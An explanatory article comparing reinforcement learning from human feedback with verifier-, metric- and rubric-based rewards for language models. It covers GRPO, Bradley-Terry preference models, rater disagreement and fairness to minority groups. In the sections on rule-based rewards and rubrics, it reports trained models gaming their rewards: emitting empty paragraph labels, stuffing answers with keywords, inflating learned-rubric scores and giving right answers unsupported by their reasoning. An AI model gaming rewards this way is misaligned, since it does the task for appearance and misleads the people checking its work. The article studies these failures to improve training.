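# Does reinforcement learning from human feedback give better language model answers than reinforcement learning alone?

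## The claim and what it compares

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. People look at pairs of answers and pick the one they prefer. A second model, the preference model, learns from those picks to score answers by how likely people are to prefer them. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that score well. OpenAI credited the method when it launched ChatGPT in 2022, and Google, Meta and Anthropic have used it since.

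Companies that sell services around RLHF often describe it as an improvement on ordinary reinforcement learning. In *Three ways RLHF is advancing large language models*, an article for prospective customers, TELUS Digital says that a model trained with RLHF can answer better than one that learns "through reinforcement learning alone", and that its answers are more accurate, more coherent and "more contextually appropriate". The company cites no experiment to support these claims. The article is undated but lists Google Bard among the breakthrough models of the day, so it probably dates from between Bard's launch in 2023 and February 2024, when Google renamed the product Gemini (Hsiao, 2024, *Bard becomes Gemini*).

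TELUS Digital has a financial interest in the claim. Its sales page, *Human intelligence led, AI-powered data solutions*, advertises data for "human-aligned preference tuning" and a pool of more than a million contributors. The claim may still be right, but the evidence for it has to come from another source.

Other vendors make claims that sound similar but differ in substance. *What is RLHF?*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, states that RLHF makes a model more accurate, but it compares the model with the same model before the extra training. Bergmann's *What is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF)?*, written for IBM, makes the narrower claim that conventional reinforcement learning struggles on tasks where nobody can define success precisely, and that human feedback captures "nuance and subjectivity" in those tasks. Only TELUS Digital compares RLHF with other reinforcement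 learning across the board, including on accuracy.

### How a language model learns to answer

Training starts with a base model, which has learned only to predict text: given a passage, it assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). A textbook example comes from Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", Meta's base model Llama 3.1 405B produced George W. Bush's name and then ran on through the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI built from that same base model, named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped. The base model already had the right name, so the further training mostly changed what came after it. (Tülu 3 went through several kinds of training, so RLHF cannot take all the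 credit.)

The usual first remedy is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to imitate those answers. This stops the model from merely continuing the text, as a base model does in Bergmann's example when it completes "teach me how to make a resumé" with "using Microsoft Word". But good example answers are expensive to write, and qualities such as tone or politeness have no single correct example. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

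Reinforcement learning needs no example answers. A learner tries something, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts so that high-reward behaviour becomes more likely. Lambert gives the example of a thermostat that earns a point whenever the room is within two degrees of the target. Its policy is the rule for switching the heater on or off at each temperature. For a language model, the prompt corresponds to the room temperature, and the whole answer corresponds to the choice of on or off. The policy is the model itself, which gives each possible answer a probability.

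In one cycle of training, the algorithm takes a prompt, such as "What is 12 × 13?", and the model samples several answers, perhaps 156, 146, 156 and 169. Each answer then receives a reward. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the rewards are 1, 0, 1 and 0, with an average of 0.5. The algorithm changes the model's parameters slightly, so that the tokens in the two above-average answers become more probable and the tokens in the other two less probable. If all four answers had earned the same reward, none would differ from the average and the model would learn nothing from this prompt.

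Algorithms differ in how they set the baseline, and many sample only one answer per prompt, but the loop is the same. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model for 60 cycles of this loop, with 1,024 prompts in each, which took about three hours on eight graphics processors.

### What "reinforcement learning alone" can mean

That loop works the same way wherever the score comes from. A program could compare the answer with 156, or a preference model could estimate how much people would like it. RLHF is therefore a kind of reinforcement learning, and TELUS Digital also calls it "a specific application of RL" in a later article, *The evolution of post-training in the age of reasoning models*. Read literally, the original claim compares RLHF with the category it belongs to.

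The earlier article suggests how the confusion arose. TELUS Digital describes RLHF there as learning from the environment and, in addition, from people, as if human feedback came on top of an ordinary reward. In the standard method for language models it comes instead of one. Lambert lists this substitution first among the changes that separate RLHF from textbook reinforcement learning. The quantity that training tries to raise is

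average of *r*(*x*, *y*) − *β* × KL(*π*, *π*₀)

where *x* is a prompt, *y* is an answer that the policy *π* samples, and *r* is the reward. The last term, the KL penalty, grows as the policy moves away from *π*₀, the model it started from, and *β* sets how heavily that counts. In RLHF, *r* is the preference model's score.

*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) kept this formula but changed the reward *r* to 10 if an automatic check found the answer correct and 0 if it did not. The paper named this method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) also defines RLVR as RLHF with a check in place of the preference model. TELUS Digital published its claim before RLVR, now the most common alternative to RLHF, got its name in autumn 2024.

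So the contrast has to be between sources of reward. Even then, "alone", or the more common "pure", can mean several things.

The reward may come from a text metric, a formula that measures how closely an answer's wording matches a reference text. A simple one counts how many of the reference summary's words appear in the model's summary.

The reward may come from a verifier, a program or model that checks the answer. For school mathematics problems, Lambert and colleagues extracted the last number in the answer and compared it with the known solution. For code, a verifier can run the program on tests.

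The Chinese company DeepSeek uses the phrase differently. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), "pure reinforcement learning" means reinforcement learning applied directly to a base model, with no supervised fine-tuning first, which is how the company made DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The word there describes the starting point. DeepSeek also used rule-based rewards for that model, which makes the two senses easy to run together, but they are independent, and researchers have tried every combination:

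| Source of reward | Training starts from a base model | Training starts after supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier | DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Tülu 3's final stage (Lambert and colleagues) |
| Preference model | Chat runs by Yin and colleagues | InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT |

The chat runs in the lower left are "pure" in DeepSeek's sense, but they are still RLHF. From here on, "pure reinforcement learning" means reinforcement learning whose reward uses no human judgement of the model's answers. The reward can come from a text metric or a verifier, and people still write the problems and reference solutions.

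TELUS Digital expects human feedback to give better answers because good reward rules are hard to design and a model will find loopholes in a bad one. The company's example is a model learning chess, which is an odd choice because winning at chess is a very clear goal. Bergmann uses board games to illustrate cases where the goal is easy to define. The argument works better for jokes or advice, where nobody can write the rule down. It also applies to RLHF, because a preference model only approximates what people want. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on reinforcement learning, treats a learned reward model as easier to exploit than a program that checks answers, and recommends making a task checkable wherever possible.

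### Two questions, and a fair way to test them

The claim covers several qualities, and an answer can have one without the others. An answer is accurate if what it states is correct, and for many questions a reference solution settles this. An answer fits its context if its tone, length and form suit the request and the person who made it, and if it addresses what that person needed. TELUS Digital also uses the word "coherent", which mostly describes fit to context.

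Lambert gives an example of two replies that differ only in fit. Someone panicking about a presentation the next day could be told briskly to practise the slides and stop overthinking, or more warmly to do one practice run and then let themselves rest. Neither reply is more correct, but most people would still prefer one. By contrast, the base model's reply about the president in 2006 gave the right name but was close to useless as an answer.

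The reasons to expect an advantage for RLHF depend on whether a question has a known answer. If it does, a verifier rewards correctness directly, while a preference model rewards it only as far as people notice and prefer correct answers. If it doesn't, a verifier has nothing to check. A result for one kind of question therefore does not apply to the other.

Much of the evidence that vendors offer compares a model before and after RLHF, as with GPT-3 and InstructGPT. Such a comparison can show that the training helped, but it does not test the claim that human preferences work better than another reward, because it includes no model trained on another reward.

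Comparing a finished RLHF model with a finished RLVR model comes closer to testing the claim, but Yin and colleagues point out that the two usually differ in their training prompts as well as their reward. Suppose the RLVR model was trained on competition mathematics and the RLHF model on everyday chat requests. If the RLHF model is then better at conversation, the cause may be the preference model or the chat requests.

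A fair test therefore changes only the reward and keeps the same starting model, prompts, algorithm and settings. When Lambert and colleagues trained against a preference model, they sampled 300,000 answers of up to 1,024 tokens. For the verifiable reward, they sampled 100,000 answers, most with a limit of 2,048 tokens. Those choices were sensible for building a model, but comparing the two runs would not isolate the effect of the reward.

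Yin and colleagues come much closer to the standard. They started every main run from the same small base model, Alibaba's Qwen3-4B-Base, used the same algorithm without a KL penalty, and drew 5,000 prompts for each run. On the competition mathematics problems, they trained the base model once with a verifier and once with a preference model that was not given the solutions.

The researchers could not train on chat requests with a verifier, because a chat request has no reference solution to compare answers with. The cleanest comparison is available for mathematics and factual questions. Being "contextually appropriate" matters most for open-ended prompts, meaning requests with no single correct answer, such as advice or an email draft. For these, researchers must either give the verifier different prompts or use a cruder automatic reward.

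The two questions require different tests. A common test of accuracy is AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong secondary-school students. Every answer is a whole number, so a program can check it.

To evaluate open-ended answers, researchers often use an LLM judge, a language model that decides which of two answers is better. In AlpacaEval 2, the judge compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with a reference model's answers. The score is how often the model wins, after a correction for answer length that Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues introduced in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024). Arena-Hard uses a similar method with difficult prompts from real users. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) reports 98.6% agreement between Arena-Hard's rankings and those of Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between anonymous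 models.

AIME measures only accuracy. The win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard combine accuracy with how well an answer reads, because a judge may prefer an answer for either reason and the score is the same.

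## Rewards that use no human judgement, and what they miss

For a school mathematics problem, the verifier can be a short program that compares the last number in the answer with the known solution. It returns 1 if they match and 0 if they do not, and nothing else in the answer affects the reward.

Even this rule can mark a correct answer wrong. Suppose the question is how many pencils 13 boxes of 12 hold. If the policy ends with "so there are 156 pencils in 13 boxes", the last number is 13, so the correct answer earns 0. Lambert and colleagues used a more flexible method to find the answer for competition problems. Half of their roughly 30,000 prompts were ordinary requests with an added constraint, such as a set number of paragraphs, rather than mathematics. They wrote a small program to check each type of constraint.

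Rewards for code can give partial credit. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a set of studies from Meta, rewarded solutions to programming puzzles by the fraction of checks they passed. For repairs to existing software, the reward was the fraction of failing tests that the repair fixed, or 0 if it broke any test that had passed before.

RLVR trains the model to raise the average of *v*(*x*, *y*) − *β* × KL(*π*, *π*₀). This is the RLHF formula with the verifier's result *v*, usually 1 or 0, as the reward. If the reward is 1 or 0 and there is no KL penalty, this average is the share of answers that pass.

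### From rewards to an update

The usual algorithm for this is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). An older algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, needs a second model, typically about as large as the policy, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO does without it and compares each reward with the average for a group of answers to the same prompt. The result is the answer's advantage:

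*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If four answers earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5. GRPO subtracts the mean from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, which gives advantages of +1, −1, −1 and +1. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so the update also makes any clumsy steps in a correct answer more probable. If only one of the four had been correct, its advantage would have been +1.73 and the others' −0.58 each, so the update reinforces a correct answer more strongly when correct answers are rare. GRPO also limits how far one update can usefully move a token's probability.

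This procedure does not require a verifier. For DeepSeekMath itself, DeepSeek sampled 64 answers to each question and took the rewards from a model it had trained on rule-based judgements of correctness. The same formula can use the scores of a preference model.

If all four answers are correct, each one's reward equals the average, so all four advantages are zero. The model therefore isn't trained to prefer a clear two-line explanation over a page of false starts that reaches the same answer.

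Groups whose answers are all right or all wrong are common. Bay and Yearick (2026) call them silent in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* and samples *G* answers, the chance of a silent group is *p*^*G* + (1 − *p*)^*G*. For a problem the model solves nine times in ten, a group of eight is silent 43% of the time. Using measured success rates for 215,608 mathematics problems, Bay and Yearick estimate that 44% of groups of eight are silent overall.

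Mixed groups do not solve the problem, because in the first example both correct answers received exactly +1. The mathematics of the objective leads to the same result. *Beyond Normalization* (2026) gives the policy that maximises it:

new probability of *y* = *π*₀(*y*) × exp(*v*(*x*, *y*) / *β*) / *Z*(*x*)

where *Z*(*x*) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. All correct answers are multiplied by the same factor. Say the starting model gives a clear correct answer a probability of 5%, a confusing correct answer 15%, and wrong answers the remaining 80%. With *β* at 0.5, the best possible policy gives them about 16%, 49% and 35%. The model has gone from being right 20% of the time to 65%, yet the confusing answer is still three times as likely as the clear one. Real training only approximates this optimum, and clarity may drift either way, but nothing in the reward favours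 it.

### What a correct final answer leaves out

Most open-ended prompts have no single correct answer. Thousands of different emails could ask a landlord to repair a boiler, and a reward that requires an exact match with a reference email would be 0 for all but one of them. A word-overlap metric such as ROUGE gives partial credit to the others, but it rewards similarity to the reference's wording, which may not be what makes an email good.

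Developers could train on mathematics and hope that the benefit carries over to other requests. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, tried this with Alibaba's small base model Qwen2.5-3B and 10,000 mathematics problems. The model's average on six mathematics tests rose from 46.1 to 51.9. Its average on five tests of following instructions and answering open-ended prompts rose from 9.6 to 22.6, a gain that looks large partly because base models start with very low scores on such tests. The same base model reached 28.8 on those five tests when it was trained against a preference model on 10,000 open-ended prompts instead. The prompts differ as well as the rewards, so this is not a fair test of the preference model, but it suggests that training on mathematics is a poor substitute for training on open-ended requests.

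A rule can also have a loophole. A program that should sort any list will pass a test on the list 3, 1, 2 if it always returns 1, 2, 3. Lambert and colleagues found loopholes in their formatting constraints. One prompt asked for the length of a pen in centimetres, in five paragraphs with dividers between them. The trained model replied with "Paragraph 1", "Paragraph 2" and so on up to "Paragraph 5", and never mentioned the pen. That reply came from one of the milder runs. When the researchers cut the KL penalty's weight *β* from 0.1 to 0.01, the model stopped producing meaningful content on these prompts.

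*Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) reports a broader test of the same problem. The researchers trained a model on checkable constraints, then removed the constraints from the prompts and asked an LLM judge how well the answers dealt with the rest of each prompt. The judge gave higher scores to the answers the model wrote before the training. The researchers proposed adding a general preference model to the reward, so that the reward would also depend on whether the answer addresses the request.

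RLVR can reward a correct final answer even when the reasoning is wrong. Jia, Zhang and Jiang (2026) give an example in *Prioritizing the Best*, from a model that works with images and text. The model reasoned its way to *X* = −11 but then put 10 in the box for the final answer. Because 10 was correct, the verifier gave full reward. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, leaves out this kind of failure when it says that RLVR can fail only if an answer passes the check without being correct.

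Jia and colleagues measured how common this is by training the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct with RLVR and testing it on five benchmarks. Average accuracy rose from 49.0% to 53.6%, but the share of answers that were both correct and consistent with their own reasoning, according to a judge model, rose only from 47.3% to 47.4%. Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from right answers that the reasoning did not support. This helps a user who needs only the answer, but it offers almost nothing to someone who wants to check or learn from the explanation.

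Their remedy also handles the group of four correct answers. A language model ranks the correct answers to each prompt by the quality of their reasoning, and the ranking adjusts the rewards. If all four answers are correct and there are no ties, the rewards from best to worst are 1.5, 1.17, 0.83 and 0.5. The average reward is still 1, but the advantages are no longer zero. Accuracy rose to 55.9%, and the share of answers that were both correct and consistent rose to 54.7%. The improvement depends on a judgement of quality, which here comes from a language model.

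### Extending the checks to open-ended answers

Since 2025, researchers have tried to give open-ended answers something like a verifier by replacing the single reference answer with several smaller checks. One approach is to write a rubric, a list of criteria that a good answer to a particular prompt should meet. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, did this for medicine and science at the data company Scale AI. They gave a language model a question and a reference answer and had it write 7 to 20 criteria, each with a label for importance. During training, a second language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, judged the policy's answers against the criteria. In one version the reward is

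*r* = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

One of their questions is how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with severe acidosis should receive in the first four hours. Suppose the rubric has three criteria: recommending about 150 milliequivalents (essential, weight 1.0), explaining why doctors correct the acidity only partly at first (important, 0.7) and noting how severe the case is (optional, 0.3). An answer that gives the dose and the severity but no explanation scores (1.0 + 0.3) / 2.0 = 0.65. RLVR is the special case with one criterion, "the final answer is correct". In another version, which performed better, the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single mark from 1 to 10.

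Gunjal and colleagues tested the method on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with marking criteria that physicians wrote. A model trained on the judge's marks without a rubric scored 23.9%. The score rose to 31.7% when the judge saw a reference answer, and to 32.0% when it instead had a rubric that a model had written without a reference. A rubric based on a reference answer gave 35.9%, slightly more than the 34.8% from rubrics that people had written. So the rubric and the reference each added about eight points, and together they added about twelve. These scores may make the method look somewhat better than it is, because GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and the main evaluations.

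None of those runs used a preference model. Jiang and colleagues, who work mainly at Huawei, compared their rubric-based judge with a preference model, using the same algorithm and number of prompts for both. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 37.2 on the five instruction and open-ended tests when trained with the judge and 37.3 when trained with the preference model, which suggests that a rubric does about as well as a preference model.

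A rubric still depends on human judgement. Somebody has to decide that the dose is essential and the severity optional, and Gunjal and colleagues set the numerical weights by hand. Experts or stronger language models had written the reference answers. The criteria are written in ordinary sentences, and *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) warns that ambiguity in them affects the training. For a criterion such as "Explains the risk clearly", a judge has to decide what counts as clear. Gunjal and colleagues used a commercial chat model as the judge, and its training very probably included human preferences.

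Jiang and colleagues tried to train without a judge. Their method, reinforcement learning with verifiable reference-based rewards (RLVRR), appeared in January 2026. GPT-4o-mini first writes up to three reference answers per prompt. It then lists the key points of each reference, picks out short keywords for every point, and writes small programs that check features of style such as length and formatting. Scoring an answer then takes only ordinary code.

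For each key point, the code finds the longest sequence of keywords that appears in the same order in the reference and the answer, allowing gaps. It divides the length of that sequence by the number of keywords in whichever text has more. If the reference has "budget, deadline, invoice", an answer with "deadline, budget, invoice" scores 2/3, because only two of the three are in the right order. An answer that gives the whole list twice scores 3/6, so repeating the list lowers the score. The content score is the average over all key points, and the final reward is the average of the content and style scores.

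When Jiang and colleagues replaced this formula with a simple count of the keywords in an answer, the policy learned to write extremely long answers that included as many keywords as possible. Its average score on the five tests fell from 31.1 to 17.8.

With the full formula, RLVRR did better from all four Qwen starting points than the preference model Skywork-Reward-V2, which topped a leading benchmark for such models in September 2025. Each cell below gives the result with the preference model, then the result with RLVRR. IFEval tests whether a model follows explicit instructions that a program can check.

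| Starting model | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | IFEval | Average of all five tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B base | 22.4 / 23.7 | 33.7 / 35.3 | 32.8 / 37.7 | 28.8 / 31.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B Instruct | 22.3 / 24.3 | 34.1 / 36.5 | 55.3 / 61.3 | 33.7 / 36.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B base | 32.8 / 33.6 | 53.5 / 54.9 | 43.2 / 47.8 | 37.3 / 39.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B Instruct | 37.6 / 41.4 | 53.6 / 55.8 | 69.1 / 70.3 | 44.5 / 46.4 |

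For three of the four models, the gain on IFEval is much larger than the gains on the two tests of open-ended answers. This may be because the style programs check length and formatting, which IFEval also tests. When training starts from the base models, RLVRR leads by 0.8 to 1.6 points on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard.

The comparison between a rule and human preferences is also imperfect, because RLVRR had reference answers written by GPT-4o-mini to work from and the preference model did not. Supervised fine-tuning on 10,000 of these references alone took the 7B base model to an average of 36.3, one point below the result with the preference model. Nobody judged the policy's answers in the RLVRR runs, but GPT-4o-mini's answers set the standard for a good answer, and human preferences probably shaped them.

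Both methods assume that a language model can recognise or produce good writing, which Li and colleagues found reason to doubt. They removed sections from good academic papers, had Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 write replacements, and used the same two models as judges. Without a rubric, the judges preferred the replacement to the human original in 63.5% to 84.6% of cases, depending on the pairing of writer and judge. With rubrics that GPT-5.6 had helped to design, the judges preferred the replacement every time. If the originals are better, a policy trained on those rubrics would learn to write worse.

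In October 2026 they published their alternative, RL-XAR (reinforcement learning from expert-aligned rubrics), which learns the rubrics from expert texts. These are sections of computer science papers, passages of published fiction (some by Pulitzer and Nobel winners), and articles that Wikipedia rates as good or featured. A model writes a competing version of each text. Another model then repeatedly revises the instructions for generating rubrics so that the expert text scores further above the competing version. Finally, GRPO trains the policy, using a language model to judge its answers against the resulting rubrics.

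The early rubrics for papers were checklists of everything the paper contained, so they rewarded a section that summarised the whole paper. The later ones rewarded leaving things out. On a scale where the human text scores 10, training raised the model Qwen3.5-27B from 2.8 to 8.2 for stories and from 8.1 to 9.6 for papers, but only from 2.7 to 4.0 for Wikipedia articles. Li and colleagues also compared texts without knowing which model had written them, and preferred the trained model to the original 19 times to 1 for stories and 16 to 2 for papers. The samples are small and the raters had developed the method, but the preference is strong.

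The learned rubrics had loopholes too. After one round of training on papers, the model scored 11.0 on the rubrics it had trained on, above the human originals. On a second set of rubrics, aimed at its remaining weaknesses, it scored 7.0, while the untrained model scored 10.4. Another round of training on both sets brought that score back to 10.4. In the stories, the average sentence grew from 13 words to 27, compared with 17 in the human texts. Adding a program that compared features such as sentence length with the human text brought the average down to 20 without changing the rubric score.

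Li and colleagues argue that RLHF cannot reach expert quality when its raters are not experts. Their main experiments do not test this, because they compare the trained model with its starting point and with other companies' models, but not with a model trained against a preference model. RL-XAR also relies more on human judgement than the other two methods do. Each example that shapes the rubrics pairs a human text with a model's text and counts the human one as better. Prize juries and Wikipedia editors had already picked out many of the human texts. These pairs are much like RLHF comparison data, except that authorship decides which text is better, so nobody has to read the two side by side.

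## How a preference model turns human comparisons into a score

The preference model in RLHF learns from tens of thousands of human choices between two answers to the same prompt, so its scores depend on how developers collect those choices.

For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI gathered 64,832 comparisons of short summaries of Reddit posts, more than half of which were about relationships. The summaries came from several models and from the posts' authors.

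The labellers were freelancers and staff of two labelling companies. They first did a paid training round that showed them which summaries the researchers preferred and why. After training, a labeller read each summary without the post and wrote down what it seemed to mean, which exposed ambiguities that someone who had read the post might miss. The labeller then compared the two summaries on a nine-point scale, from confident that one was better to confident that the other was. The instructions gave most weight to capturing the essence of the post and least to matching its style. The researchers gave regular feedback and dismissed the weakest performers, so the data reflects the preferences of people trained to judge as the researchers did.

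People often disagreed about the comparisons. On one set, labellers made the same choice as researchers 77% of the time (±2 points), and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time (±4 points), so the two rates were about the same. Guessing would give 50%. Across the training data, two labellers agreed 72% of the time. Agreement between researchers rose to about 95% on comparisons they had discussed, which suggests that much of the disagreement came from missed details or unsettled criteria, although discussion can also make people conform.

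Taking the majority of three labels raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. The team still usually collected one label per pair, to cover more pairs with the same labour.

Marks out of ten would seem to carry more information than a choice between two answers. But one person's 7 may be another person's 5, and a tired rater may mark differently in the evening than in the morning. A comparison needs no shared scale. The price is that a choice does not record how much better the winner was. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, show why this matters. If people could give honest marks on a common scale, ordinary regression would learn the average mark for each answer, even if the raters disagreed. Comparisons offer no such guarantee. (The OpenAI labellers did record their confidence, but the training used only which summary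 won.)

### From choices to scores

A preference model is usually a language model with a different last layer. It produces one number, *r*(*x*, *y*), for a prompt *x* and an answer *y*, instead of a probability for each possible next token. The new layer starts with random weights, so the first scores mean nothing.

To learn from comparisons, the model needs a rule that connects scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. If two answers to the same prompt have scores *r*₁ and *r*₂, then

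P(first answer preferred) = exp(*r*₁) / (exp(*r*₁) + exp(*r*₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*₁ − *r*₂)))

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a larger gap brings the probability closer to 1. Training minimises the average of

loss = −ln P(the answer the person chose)

Suppose the model scores one answer 2.0 and the other 0.5. From the gap of 1.5, it assigns a probability of 0.82 to a person preferring the first. The loss is −ln 0.82 = 0.20 if the person picks the first answer and −ln 0.18 = 1.70 if they pick the second. Either way, the update raises the score of the chosen answer and lowers that of the other. The update is proportional to the probability the model gave to the choice the person did not make, which is 0.18 in the first case and 0.82 in the second, so the less expected choice moves the scores about 4.5 times as much.

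If 100 people compared these two answers and 82 chose the first, the pushes would balance and the gap would stay at 1.5. If only 60 chose it, the gap would settle at 0.41. The gap therefore reflects how many people prefer an answer, so a narrow gap can mean either that people barely care or that they care a great deal and disagree. Most pairs have only one label, so the model has to estimate these shares from choices between similar answers to similar prompts. In the summarisation project, doubling the number of comparisons raised accuracy by only about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8.

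Scores of 12.0 and 10.5 would give the same probability as 2.0 and 0.5, because both pairs differ by 1.5. Liu, Shi and Sun point out that comparisons can reveal only differences between scores. Stiennon and colleagues chose the zero point so that the Reddit posters' own summaries scored 0 on average. The zero point doesn't affect GRPO, because the algorithm subtracts the group's average from every reward.

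### What the formula assumes

Giving each answer one number assumes a single scale of quality. If a brief reply scores above a warm one, and the warm one above a thorough one, then the brief reply must also score above the thorough one. Each rater may be consistent in this way while the group is not. Take three raters:

- the first ranks them brief, warm, thorough;
- the second ranks them warm, thorough, brief;
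- the third ranks them thorough, brief, warm.

Two of the three raters prefer the brief reply to the warm one, two prefer the warm reply to the thorough one, and two prefer the thorough reply to the brief one. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle, and the Bradley-Terry model gives all three replies the same score. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that at least one such cycle becomes almost certain as the number of raters grows. Results like this depend on assumptions about how much people's tastes vary, and cycles should be rarer where most raters want the same thing.

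The formula also treats raters as interchangeable. In the usual interpretation, each answer has one underlying value, and raters' choices vary around it at random. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) offers another interpretation, in which each rater would always make the same choice when shown the same answers but has a personal bias, and these biases follow a particular statistical distribution. Both interpretations treat disagreement as noise around a shared value, which is reasonable if one rater overlooked an error but not if two raters want different things.

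Preference modelling assumes that a person's choice reveals what they value. Liu, Shi and Sun give an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's conversations with language models. Someone asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma", who had left office. Another named Cyril Ramaphosa in a full sentence and advised checking a recent source, and the person preferred that answer. The data record this choice but not the reason for it. The reason could be the correct name, the length or the caution, and only a large number of varied comparisons can separate these.

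Raters can also misjudge which answer will help them. *RLHS* (2025) points out that a person rating advice has to predict how well it will work out, and that the answer can influence this prediction. Some raters favour an agreeable or confident answer. A rater who knows that everyone's choices are combined into one score may also have a reason to pick an answer they don't prefer, as Siththaranjan and colleagues show with results from voting theory.

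### When raters want different things

Suppose half the people who ask about a blood test are patients and half are doctors. Patients want plain words, doctors want technical detail, and each person always picks the answer that is more useful to them. There are four possible answers, and people compare every pair equally often.

| Answer | Usefulness to patients | Usefulness to doctors | Average usefulness | Comparisons won | Bradley-Terry score |
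|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 10 | 0 | 5 | 50% | 0.00 |
| Technical | 0 | 10 | 5 | 50% | 0.00 |
| Halfway | 3 | 3 | 3 | 67% | 0.53 |
| Halfway, badly worded | 2 | 2 | 2 | 33% | −0.53 |

The halfway answer gets the highest score, although it is not much use to anyone. Every doctor ranks it below the technical answer and above the plain one, and every patient does the opposite. It scores highest only because everyone prefers it to its badly worded version. Always giving the plain answer would be more useful on average, and giving each group its own answer would be better still.

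Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, given unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model, Bradley-Terry training ranks answers by the average share of comparisons each would win against the others. This voting rule is called the Borda count. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that it rewards broad acceptability and can favour bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike.

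The halfway answer leads only because the table includes a badly worded near-copy of it. Without that copy, the three remaining answers would tie. Halpern and colleagues consider this a particular risk for language models, which often produce many paraphrases of one answer, and describe a correction that gives less weight to answers that closely resemble many others. They also prove that a preference model that computes the score as a weighted sum of fixed features of the text can rank one answer above another that every rater prefers, because one set of weights has to fit all the comparisons at once. The proof constructs a case where this happens but does not show how common such cases are.

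When groups of raters disagree, the score tends to reflect the preferences of the larger group. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises American students on college admissions. Most of the raters come from well-off families and have no use for information about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. RLHF would then teach the chatbot to mention the grants less, which would help most users slightly but seriously hurt the few who need them.

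*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with film reviews that produced this effect. The majority in the data preferred positive text and did not care about length, while the minority preferred short text and did not care about tone. A model trained on a single score wrote very positive text but did not meet the minority's preference for short text. The researchers also prove a lower limit on how badly a single score must serve a group. This limit rises as the group's tastes become more distinctive and as its share of the population falls.

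Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much average usefulness can be lost by training on a single score. They divide the best average usefulness that any one policy could achieve by the average that the trained policy achieves. A policy that always gave the halfway answer in the table would have a ratio of 5/3, or about 1.7. The worst-case ratio depends on how decisively people choose. Suppose usefulness runs from 0 to 1 and a difference in usefulness is multiplied by *s* before it enters the Bradley-Terry formula, so a larger *s* means more decisive choices. When *s* is large, no method that gets one comparison from each person can guarantee a ratio below about *s*/2. For RLHF, the worst-case ratio is at least about *s*, and it can grow exponentially with *s* if the policy has to stay close to its starting model.

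In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues trace the exponential result to a mismatch between the answers that people compared and the answers that the starting model tends to write. If the two match and the training caps extreme rewards, the worst case for RLHF is proportional to *s*, which is the best possible apart from a constant factor. Haghtalab is an author of both papers. The practical lesson is to collect comparisons of the model's own answers. The newer result does not remove the concern about the Pell Grants, because answers can serve people well on average and still neglect a minority.

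One of several proposed remedies is to ask each person for more than one comparison. If everybody compares only one pair, an indifferent population looks the same as one split between strong, opposite tastes. Halpern and colleagues report that, under some conditions, two comparisons per person can be enough to identify the kinds of rater and how common each kind is.

Siththaranjan and colleagues use one preference model but have it predict a range of scores for each answer. A wide range suggests that raters may disagree. They tested this on data from Anthropic in which raters judged some comparisons on helpfulness and others on refusing harmful requests. The method detected the conflict without labels showing which criterion applied to each comparison.

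Chakraborty and colleagues instead sort raters into groups by their choices, fit a preference model to each group, and train the policy to raise the score of whichever group it serves worst. In the blood test example, such a policy could give the plain answer half the time and the technical one the other half. Each group would then get an average usefulness of 5 instead of 3.

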